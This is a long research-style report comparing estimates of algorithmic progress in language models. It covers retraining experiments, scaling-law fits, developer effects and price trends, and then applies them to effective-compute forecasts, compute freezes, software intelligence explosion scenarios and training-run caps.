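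Improving the data contributes more than improving the model recipe in either order, but the difference is very small if the model recipe improves first. Patel and Han's main result, that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models, depends on measuring each improvement separately. Their results support the claim that data contributed more than models in small training runs, but not such a precise ratio.

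### Whether the split holds for larger models

Patel and Han doubt that the same split applies to the largest models. Small models can store relatively little, so they benefit from carefully selected text. Larger models may be able to learn from a broader collection without the poor-quality parts doing much harm. Strict filtering also shrinks a dataset, so a developer who needs trillions of tokens would have to repeat the data many times. This matters especially for leading companies, whose models can train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens for their size.

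At larger scales, however, newer datasets would have a large advantage simply because they contain more text. OpenWebText was large enough for a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a compute-optimal run at the 2023 scale of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP needs about 370 billion tokens, which would take 41 passes over OpenWebText. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a claim that one carefully filtered dataset saved a factor of 10 in a study that used 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, so large savings from data may not be limited to very small runs.

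The model multiplier probably leaves out the most valuable work on architecture. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (Beren, 2026) rejects the idea that architecture research is mostly a search for small changes that lower the loss. Patel and Han likewise argue that the main contribution of this research was to make larger training runs possible. As models and computing clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become too slow to be practical. A method that prevents this has little value at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the old recipe still works, and the multiplier can't measure its value at a scale where the old recipe would fail.

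Patel and Han also list tuning and the choice of benchmark as limitations. If the newer recipes needed different settings for such small models, the 3.7 would be too low. The benchmarks probably favour the newer datasets, because developers increasingly choose text that helps models answer questions like those in the benchmarks. A reader who commented on the article also objected to the metric. In Beren's comparison, Llama 2 can probably answer more questions than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. The newer data might have a multiplier below 1 on a test of that knowledge.

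*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* arrives at a more even split by a different route. It starts with the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 with nanochat, which it puts at about 600-fold, and suggests the following factors:

- 6 for cheaper hardware
- 5 for better learning algorithms
- 2.5 for more efficient use of the hardware
- 8 for better data

These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600. Multiplying them assumes that the gains are independent, so we can't use them to test whether that is true. They do show that a factor of about 10 from data is compatible with the overall factor of 600.

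Data and algorithms are harder to separate when models produce training data. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% as much training compute, a multiplier of about 33. But if BERT's own training is included, the total is 103% of the original compute and the multiplier falls to 0.97. A developer still saves compute if they already have the larger model or train many small ones from it.

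Some data is useful only with a particular algorithm. One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The problems would have been of little use before researchers developed the training method, and the method needs the problems. An experiment can measure how much the two improve a model together, but the share of the improvement credited to each depends on which one the experimenters add first.

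## Estimating a yearly rate from published models

Researchers can also estimate progress without retraining old models. They collect published results from different years and work out how much less compute newer models needed to match older ones. The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This method can include models far too large for anyone to retrain as an experiment. But compute, data and algorithms all changed together, so the estimated rate depends heavily on how researchers separate their effects.

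### Drawing a line through models of equal performance

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and see how fast their training compute fell. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried this with three models as targets. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, compared with 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM. At these rates, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of 4.1, 3.3 and 1.7, respectively.

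The method is fragile because few models with known training compute reach the same level of performance. Anson Ho gives an extreme example in a 2026 survey for Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

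### A scaling law that changes with time

Ho and Besiroglu's team therefore fitted one formula to many models. They gathered data on over 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and could use about 231 that had a known size, amount of training text, release date and test loss. The losses were measured on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection. Researchers have used both for many years, so the scores of old and new models can be compared.

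The formula is Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law with one change. The parameters N and tokens D become effective quantities that grow with the release date Y:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y₀ is a reference date, and α′ and β′ are yearly growth rates. A newer model therefore has the same loss as an older one with more parameters and more text. The formula omits the irreducible loss term because the data were too noisy to estimate it, and including it made little difference to the halving time.

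The growth rates come from comparing the effect of time with the effect of scale. In the fit, a year of progress lowers the data penalty by about 3.5% for the same amount of text. Without that progress, the same reduction would take about 2.5 times as much text, because the exponent β is only 0.040. The equivalent factor for parameters is 1.06. Compute is roughly 6ND, so multiplying the two factors gives a rate of about 2.6× a year. In the median over repeated fits to resampled data, the compute needed to reach the same loss halves every 8.4 months, a rate of 2.7× a year.

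Almost all of this gain appears to come from using data more efficiently, but the split between data and parameters isn't reliable. Resampled fits that give faster progress in data tend to give slower progress in parameters, and neither rate is statistically significant on its own. The combined rate is more stable. The formula also can't separate better text from better use of the same text, so "algorithmic progress" here includes improvements in data quality.

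Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The ten best versions gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, close to the main result.

Many citations of this work understate its uncertainty. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year. The version published at NeurIPS gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. Ho explains in the survey that the interval widened after a data update, and that a bug Parker Whitfill found in the code barely changed the numbers.

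### Where the 22,000 comes from

Ho and colleagues extended the trend over 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Nobody has observed a gain that large, and no comparison in their dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain, partly because early researchers didn't train models with very large budgets.

The total is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over exactly nine years, a halving every 8.4 months gives about 7,400, and one every 7.8 months gives about 15,000. The published interval runs from 2 to 22 months. A halving every 22 months gives only 30, while one every 2 months gives more than 10¹⁶. The data therefore do little to rule out implausibly fast progress, and 22,000 is best read as an illustration of the trend.

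### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Physical compute accounts for about 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models, one older and one newer, and divided the credit for the newer model's better performance among four factors: the number of parameters, the amount of text, and how efficiently the model uses each. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The improvement from changing one factor from its old value to its new one depends on which factors have already changed, so the researchers averaged over every possible order of changes.

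| Older model | Newer model | Credit to more parameters and text | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Comparisons like these produced the often-quoted result that compute contributed 60–95% of the gains and algorithms 5–40%. The range reflects the choice of models, so it isn't a confidence interval.

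The shares for recent pairs are low because compute grew very quickly around the time of GPT-2, while algorithms in the formula improve at the same rate every year. A model released a year later gets one year of algorithmic progress whatever its developers did, so a low share doesn't mean that researchers were running out of ideas. When Ho and colleagues let the rate of progress change at a chosen date, they found no sign of a slowdown after the transformer appeared.

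### What the transformer was worth

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's effect by adding a term that lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage. They fitted it to 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The estimated reduction was 4.6%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 7.0%.

They then calculated how much extra compute would produce the same reduction. The median was 7.2 times as much, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The formula for turning a loss gap into a multiplier gives a similar figure. The exponents from the main fit give a compute exponent of about 0.025, and 1/0.954 raised to the power 1/0.025 is about 6.5. A multiplier of 7.2 is about 20% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress.

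The factor of about 60 mentioned earlier for the same change comes from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute.

The 7.2 figure is probably too low for large models. A fixed percentage reduction gives nearly the same multiplier at every scale (6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵), but the retraining experiments found that the transformer's advantage grows quickly with scale. Ho and colleagues also didn't control for context length, and transformers benefit more than recurrent networks from long contexts.

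### The objection that some laboratories have better algorithms

The formula assumes that everyone has equally good algorithms at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption could badly distort the estimated rate, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

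Whitfill simplifies the formula by considering only data and taking logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

Here β_year is the effect of a year's progress on the logarithm of the loss, and ε is the part of a developer's algorithmic quality that the release date doesn't explain. Researchers can't observe ε, so they leave it out of the fit. The yearly rate of progress is β_year/β.

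If developers with better algorithms also use more text, their losses are low for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole difference to the text. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If developers with better algorithms use less text, the errors go the other way.

Either pattern is plausible. A company with excellent engineers may have both the largest datasets and the best methods, but a company that can beat its rivals with a modest dataset has less reason to pay for a huge one.

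To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated losses for the dataset sizes and dates in Ho and colleagues' collection, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when hidden quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much hidden quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume.

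Some evidence suggests that the real estimate is too high. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithms fixed, give a β of about 0.37, roughly nine times the 0.040 in Ho and colleagues' fit. If we keep the estimated effect of time but use the experimental β, data efficiency improves by about 10% a year instead of about 150%.

Ho and colleagues had noticed the low exponents and explained them differently. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In much of that range, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law has a similar slope to Hoffmann and colleagues', despite its much smaller exponents, so the two laws are hard to tell apart using this data. Whitfill also calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, since the exponents could differ for many reasons.

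In the survey, Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating for the 2024 estimate, but still thinks progress is fast because several methods agree. Most of those methods use published models and could share the same bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho's case study is more useful. It compares GPT-3 with the open model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute and did much better on MMLU. Ho uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to estimate a rate of 2× to 5× a year, though this is based on only one pair of models and one benchmark.

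### Estimating each developer's efficiency

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, drop the assumption of equal algorithms. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they relate scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer.

Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5× a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. On a test of difficult mathematics, the factor was 11, or about 4.4× a year.

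Differences between developers were larger. To reach the same score, DeepSeek's models needed 2.3 times less compute than those of small developers, and Microsoft's needed about 60 times less. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. The calculation counts only each model's own parameters and tokens, so some of these gaps probably reflect training on the outputs of larger models.

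These results make the assumption of equal algorithms hard to defend, but they don't remove Whitfill's objection. The regression gives each developer one fixed level of efficiency for the whole period, so a company that finds a better recipe and then decides to use more compute on it would still bias the estimate.

Mertens and colleagues agree with Ho and colleagues that compute matters most for the best models. The top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B in the first period to GPT-4.5 in the last. Scale explained 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold over the same time, or 8,000-fold if small developers are included. How much algorithms seem to matter therefore depends on whether researchers study the most capable models or the most efficient ones.

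### The objection that progress follows compute

In Ho and colleagues' formula, efficiency improves over time. If an old invention gives larger efficiency gains as training runs grow, the formula counts those gains as steady algorithmic progress, even though they come from the growth in compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this with a familiar problem in economics. Economists often measure technological progress as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. Researchers similarly treat any improvement that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. This method works only if better algorithms help equally at every scale.

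The paper gives an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Suppose capability is compute times algorithm quality, and quality above the level of compute has no effect. With compute at 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 does nothing until compute grows too.

The data from published models aren't enough to tell how much this matters. Ho and colleagues tested formulas in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these formulas predicted the losses almost as well as their main one. The data are therefore consistent with algorithms either shifting the loss curve or making it steeper.

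*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* concludes that the eight-month halving is mostly an artefact of the estimation method. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and well-chosen settings, have probably given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. This is a rough judgement by a writer with no experience of training language models. The objection to the eight-month figure is strongest when the figure is used to measure how quickly researchers find new methods. It is weaker when the figure is used to measure savings in training, because the growing benefit of an old method is still a real saving.

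### Replacing loss with a capability score

Losses on Wikipedia text are little help in judging recent models, which developers mostly evaluate with benchmarks. Individual benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The researchers give each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

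The researchers estimate algorithmic progress from the relationship

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from families of Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. This avoids Whitfill's problem at this step. The estimate of Δb, the rise in b over a year, comes from the most capable models, excluding those known to have learned from a larger model's outputs. The yearly multiplier is e^(Δb/k), which is about 6 for an average k of 0.168 and a Δb of 0.297.

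| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Multiplier per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

The result depends mostly on k, which is estimated from only four models in each family. In the Llama 3.1 family, extra compute seems to raise capability less than in other families, so a given improvement over time equals much more compute. The researchers suspect this family is misleading but found no good reason to exclude it. Using the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate from 6 to 9.

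Some other estimates based on capability are higher still. Ho's survey lists a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, who fitted lines through models of similar capability and got a median of 16× a year. His overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. A statistical model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gave a lower estimate of about 3×, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×.

### The falling cost of using a model

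*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also reports a rate of about 3× a year, but for running models, not training them. It combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens models used on each benchmark to estimate how quickly the price of a given score fell.

Prices can fall because of competition or cheaper chips, so the researchers tried to remove both effects. They looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so sellers have little room for large profit margins. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it fell by a factor of 3.2 a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8).

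That figure covers only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. When the researchers included every open-weight model, the adjusted rate was 0.85×, so a given score became slightly more expensive, although the interval of 0.4× to 1.7× is also consistent with no change. The rate also depended on the score. Across open and closed models, before adjusting for hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

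A fall in running costs doesn't imply an equal fall in training compute, because developers can use more training compute to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that most of the fall in running costs comes from distillation, in which small models learn from the largest ones and so improve when those improve.

### A public record at a fixed loss

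The NanoGPT speedrun avoids many of these problems because contestants publish their code, training times and loss curves. They compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, in the least time on fixed hardware. In the main contest, the model can use about 124 million parameters per token, as many as the smallest GPT-2. Everyone uses the same data, so better data can't explain the faster times.

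Contestants started from a 2024 reproduction of GPT-2. By 2026, they had cut the FLOP needed to match its loss by a factor of almost 30. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations rather than running them faster, though the original code was already well optimized.

The yearly rate depends on the starting date. GPT-2 is a 2019 design, so spreading the gain over 2019 to 2026 gives about 1.6× a year. The contest began in 2024, and spreading the same gain over about two years gives roughly 5× a year. The longer period is a fairer measure of the field's progress, because many winning entries used ideas that researchers had developed since 2019.

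Even 1.6× may overstate general progress, since contestants optimize for one loss, one dataset and one machine, and some of their tricks don't work on larger models. But a contest with small models also can't measure improvements that mainly help large ones.

### Ho's best guess and a later pooled estimate

In the 2026 survey, Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This estimate includes post-training, which most others only partly capture because developers rarely publish how much compute it uses. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of about 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

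The 10× figure is a judgement, and Ho says it could change from one day to the next. Ho also notes that a rate of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two architectures don't seem different enough to explain a gap that large. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements account for much of it, but isn't sure they are enough.

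Other researchers use lower figures. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the estimate of 6× from capability scores, but uses a deliberately cautious growth rate of 10× a year for effective compute. It puts growth in physical compute at about 4× a year, which leaves about 2.5× a year for algorithms.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) reaches the same number, 2.5× a year, by taking a weighted average of four estimates. The estimate from inference prices gets half the weight because the paper uses the rate for the cost of running AI researchers. The other half is divided equally among the eight-month halving, an estimate for image classifiers, and the small part of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' reconstruction that doesn't depend on scale. The four estimates range from 1.1× to 3.2× a year, and the average has a 95% range of 1.5× to 7.5×.

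That range is probably too narrow. Tadepalli uses the preprint's interval for the halving time and applies the same width to the reconstruction's estimate, which has no interval of its own. With the wider interval from the published version, the same method gives a range of about 1.4× to 15×.

### Comparing the rates

The table includes two estimates from retraining for comparison.

| Source | Method | Period | Scale | What stays fixed | Rate per year |
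|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Contest records | 2019–2026 | 124 million parameters | Loss on FineWeb, with the same data | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han | Retraining with old and new recipes and data | 2019–2025 | Up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Average score on ten benchmarks | 1.6× |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Retraining, then extrapolation | 2012–2023 | Extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP | Loss on web text | 2.1× |
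| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Scaling law fitted to published models | 2012–2023 | Mostly 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP | Loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank | 2.7× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression with developer effects | 2022–2025 | Small models to the frontier | MMLU-Pro score | about 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Trend in capability at equal compute | Up to 2025 | Frontier models | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) |
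| Ho's survey for Epoch AI | Judgement from several estimates | Recent years | Frontier models | General capability, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price trend, adjusted for hardware | 2024–2025 | Open-weight models | GPQA Diamond score, measured by running cost | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) |

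The widest gap is between 1.6× for the speedrun and 10× for Ho's best guess. Much of it arises because Ho's figure includes better data, post-training and any benefit from larger models, all of which the speedrun excludes. Benchmarks also tend to show faster progress than loss on ordinary text, because developers aim for high scores.

Scale probably explains some of the rest. Both estimates of 1.6× come from small models, while the higher estimates come mostly from larger models, where the transformer and better compute allocation save more compute. Patel and Han's estimate includes better data and is still low, so data alone can't explain the difference between small experiments and frontier models.

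The estimated rate also depends on which models a study includes. Studies of the best or most efficient models at each date find faster progress than studies of all models. Some of the most efficient small models also learned from larger ones, whose training compute isn't included in the small models' totals.

Several estimates are close to 3× a year, but they don't confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving time, Amodei's guess of about 4× a year and the fall in inference prices, and argues they describe three different things. Amodei's figure may include better use of hardware, which a FLOP count leaves out. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts published estimates between 3× and 60× a year, but cites only work by Ho and colleagues and by Scher. The retraining studies and the speedrun extend the range below 3×, mainly because they measure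 a narrower kind of progress.

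## Using the estimates in forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4× a year and the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three each year, effective compute grows 12× a year. This calculation treats the two trends as independent. If better methods produce gains partly because training runs keep growing, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

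### From a yearly rate to effective compute

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁶ FLOP. If that grows 4× a year, the largest run in three years will use 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If methods are 27 times as efficient by then, that run should perform as well as a run using 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. This larger figure is the run's effective compute. To predict capability from it, the forecaster also needs a relationship between the two, such as a scaling law or a trend in benchmark scores.

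The published rates of algorithmic progress differ enough to change the three-year projection by a factor of more than 200:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 6.4× | 260× |
| 3× | 12× | 1,700× |
| 10× | 40× | 64,000× |

The difference in capability is smaller. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the last row gives about twice as much progress as the first. Forecasters also have to avoid counting a gain twice, as they would if they applied a separate data multiplier to a 10× rate that already includes better data and post-training.

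Claims about faster progress need the same care with logarithms. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed forecasters on how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. It calls this a threefold acceleration. If growth started at 12× a year, a threefold acceleration would raise it to 12³, or 1,728×, a year, because tripling the speed cubes the yearly multiplier.

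### If compute stops growing

If compute stopped growing but algorithmic progress continued at 3× a year, effective compute would still grow 27-fold in three years. But if algorithmic progress depends entirely on growth in compute, effective compute would stop growing too.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, propose a model of the second kind. They forecast METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In their model, investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress. They note that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive from this that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. They describe their experimental evidence for the theory as limited.

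A simple formula covers both cases and those in between:

algorithmic progress per year = a × c^s

Here c is the yearly growth in compute, a is the progress that would continue without it, and s sets how strongly progress depends on it. Each row below reproduces the original 12× a year when compute grows 4×:

| Assumption | a | s | Effective compute if compute grows 2× a year | If compute is frozen | Frozen for three years |
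|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 3 | 0 | 6× | 3× | 27× |
| Half depends on compute, on a logarithmic scale | 1.73 | 0.40 | 4.6× | 1.7× | 5.2× |
| Depends entirely on compute | 1 | 0.79 | 3.5× | 1× | 1× |

We can't tell from past trends which row is right, because all three fit a period of steady growth equally well. The retraining experiments somewhat support the middle row, because the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows with a similar power of compute, but this result is for only one old baseline.

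The effect on algorithmic progress also depends on which kind of compute stops growing. Larger training runs increase the gain from methods researchers already have, while more compute for experiments helps them find new ones. A company that stopped enlarging its training runs but kept buying chips for experiments would lose only the first benefit.

### Past progress at a fixed budget

Tillman, writing for Forethought in August 2026, used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study to estimate how much past algorithmic progress would have occurred without larger training runs. From 2017 to 2025, the projected efficiency gain is 21,400-fold if training compute grows as it did, but only 155-fold if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore halves about every 7 months (about 3.5× a year) in the first case and every 13 months (about 1.9× a year) in the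 second.

Both halving times depend on using 2017 as the starting date. In a survey for Epoch AI, Ho takes a similar total from the same study and gets 2.23× a year, which implies a period of about 12 years. Over 12 years, the 155-fold gain would average only about 1.5× a year. But whatever the period, holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP removes about half the progress on a logarithmic scale.

As Tillman points out, nearly all the remaining progress comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, so the average is a poor guide to the rate of progress since then. Gundlach and colleagues now attribute a factor of 2.6 to mixture-of-experts models and smaller changes, which is only about 1.2× a year when spread over 2017 to 2023. The real rate was probably higher, because the reconstruction leaves out better data, post-training and some architectural changes.

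A higher fixed budget would also give a faster rate, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is larger there. A forecast for companies that already train models with 10²⁶ FLOP therefore can't use the rate for 10¹⁸ FLOP without adjusting it.

### Could better software alone speed up progress?

Progress at fixed compute matters most for whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. In such an explosion, AI systems would take over AI research and improve the software they run on. The improved systems would then do more or better research, so progress would accelerate without more chips.

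Models of this feedback represent the returns to research by a number, r. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r, so doubling efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI researchers do twice as much work each month whenever efficiency doubles, progress accelerates when r is above 1. For example, if r is 2, total effort has to grow only 1.4-fold for the next doubling, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If r is 0.5, total effort has to grow fourfold, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

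According to Ho, published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and assume that software improves about 3× a year. Ho's best guess is 10×, which Ho thinks would make r several times higher. But for the same research effort, r should rise only about 2.1-fold, the ratio of the logarithms of 10 and 3. Scale dependence, however, lowers r. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithmic progress would be half as fast if training compute were constant. That would halve r and could "very plausibly" prevent an intelligence explosion.

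Together, the two corrections would leave r almost unchanged. This calculation is rough because the halving comes from pre-training loss, while the 10× also includes data and post-training.

Ho sees reasons to doubt both sides. Existing models of an explosion assume that progress comes only from research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments, so they attribute to it gains that came from larger training runs. Discoveries big enough to make up for a freeze in compute are probably hard to find, or researchers would have found them already.

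However, the evidence for a compute bottleneck comes mostly from one study's long extrapolation. Capabilities also improved in the year before Ho's survey without much growth in training compute. Ho attributes this improvement more to better data than to scale-dependent methods. Better training tasks might keep raising capability at a fixed compute budget. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before, but still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

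Tillman argues that scale dependence could move a forecast in either direction. Progress could be slower because the past rate at fixed compute was lower than people thought. It could be faster because each increase in scale may make a new set of methods useful. If companies first reached 10³² FLOP and AI systems then took over the research, those systems might find many improvements that don't work at 10²⁷ FLOP, and past progress would be a poor guide to what they could find.

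The second argument mainly widens the range of possible outcomes. It includes no estimate of how many methods a new pool would contain, and it applies to a freeze that follows a large expansion of compute. The lower past rate is more relevant to a freeze at today's scale.

### The compute needed to find an improvement

Researchers may be able to discover a method in small experiments even if it saves more compute at large scale. Josephson argues that the biggest advances have needed large amounts of compute to develop and test, and that this makes a software-only explosion harder. But the transformer, the main example, already had a large advantage in small training runs, so researchers could see that it was useful long before it reached its full value.

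Josephson discusses a related objection from Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few experiments can be as large as the biggest training runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100 GPUs at a leading company, enough to reveal many effects that a university laboratory would miss.

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. About half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 GPUs. Among innovations that needed substantial resources, however, the requirement doubled each year.

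Barnett's result is good evidence that limits on compute wouldn't stop algorithmic research. It is weaker evidence about how much those limits would slow progress, because counting innovations gives a small improvement the same weight as a large one.

### Limits on the size of training runs

A limit on training compute becomes less restrictive as methods improve. One proposed international agreement, which Tillman discusses, would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Here is what a run at that limit would be worth after five years, measured in today's methods:

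| Progress per year under the limit | Equivalent budget after five years |
|---|---|
| 3× | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1.9× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1.2× | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

If algorithms improve at 3× a year, regulators would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the fifth year to keep the most capable permitted model at the same level. Partly for this reason, the agreement would also restrict algorithmic research. Tillman concludes that if much of the threefold rate depends on training runs getting larger, a fixed limit would last longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. This follows for improvements in pre-training, but regulators would still have to allow for post-training and for small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones trained before the limit.

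The opposite policy, allowing larger runs while slowing algorithmic research, looks harder. *AI 2040*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. As runs grew, known scale-dependent methods would become more valuable even if nobody invented new ones. New methods would also be easier to notice. Tillman points out that a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000 in 2026, and researchers could hardly miss either improvement.

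### What small developers gain

Forecasts of how quickly a capability will spread often assume that a small developer benefits from new methods as much as a large one. If training efficiency improves by a steady 3× a year, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about six years without buying more chips. At 1.9× a year, it would take almost 11 years.

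Scale-dependent methods, such as the mixture-of-experts designs that Tian and colleagues tested, lengthen the wait because they give the small developer a smaller multiplier. It may also be unable to run experiments large enough to identify the best methods, although it can copy those that others publish.

Josephson gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of what a developer with limited hardware can do. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. But DeepSeek still trained at a very large scale, where its most important methods work best. Josephson expects export controls on chips to slow such discoveries without stopping progress. Regulations that apply only above a certain number of FLOP remain hard to design, because some improvements also help smaller runs.

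### What pre-training loss leaves out

Most of the evidence on scale dependence comes from pre-training loss, but some of the largest recent gains came from reinforcement learning. In this later stage, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up relative to a steady trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that reinforcement learning raised capability using only a fraction of total training compute. If so, a forecast based on pre-training multipliers would have missed much of the improvement.

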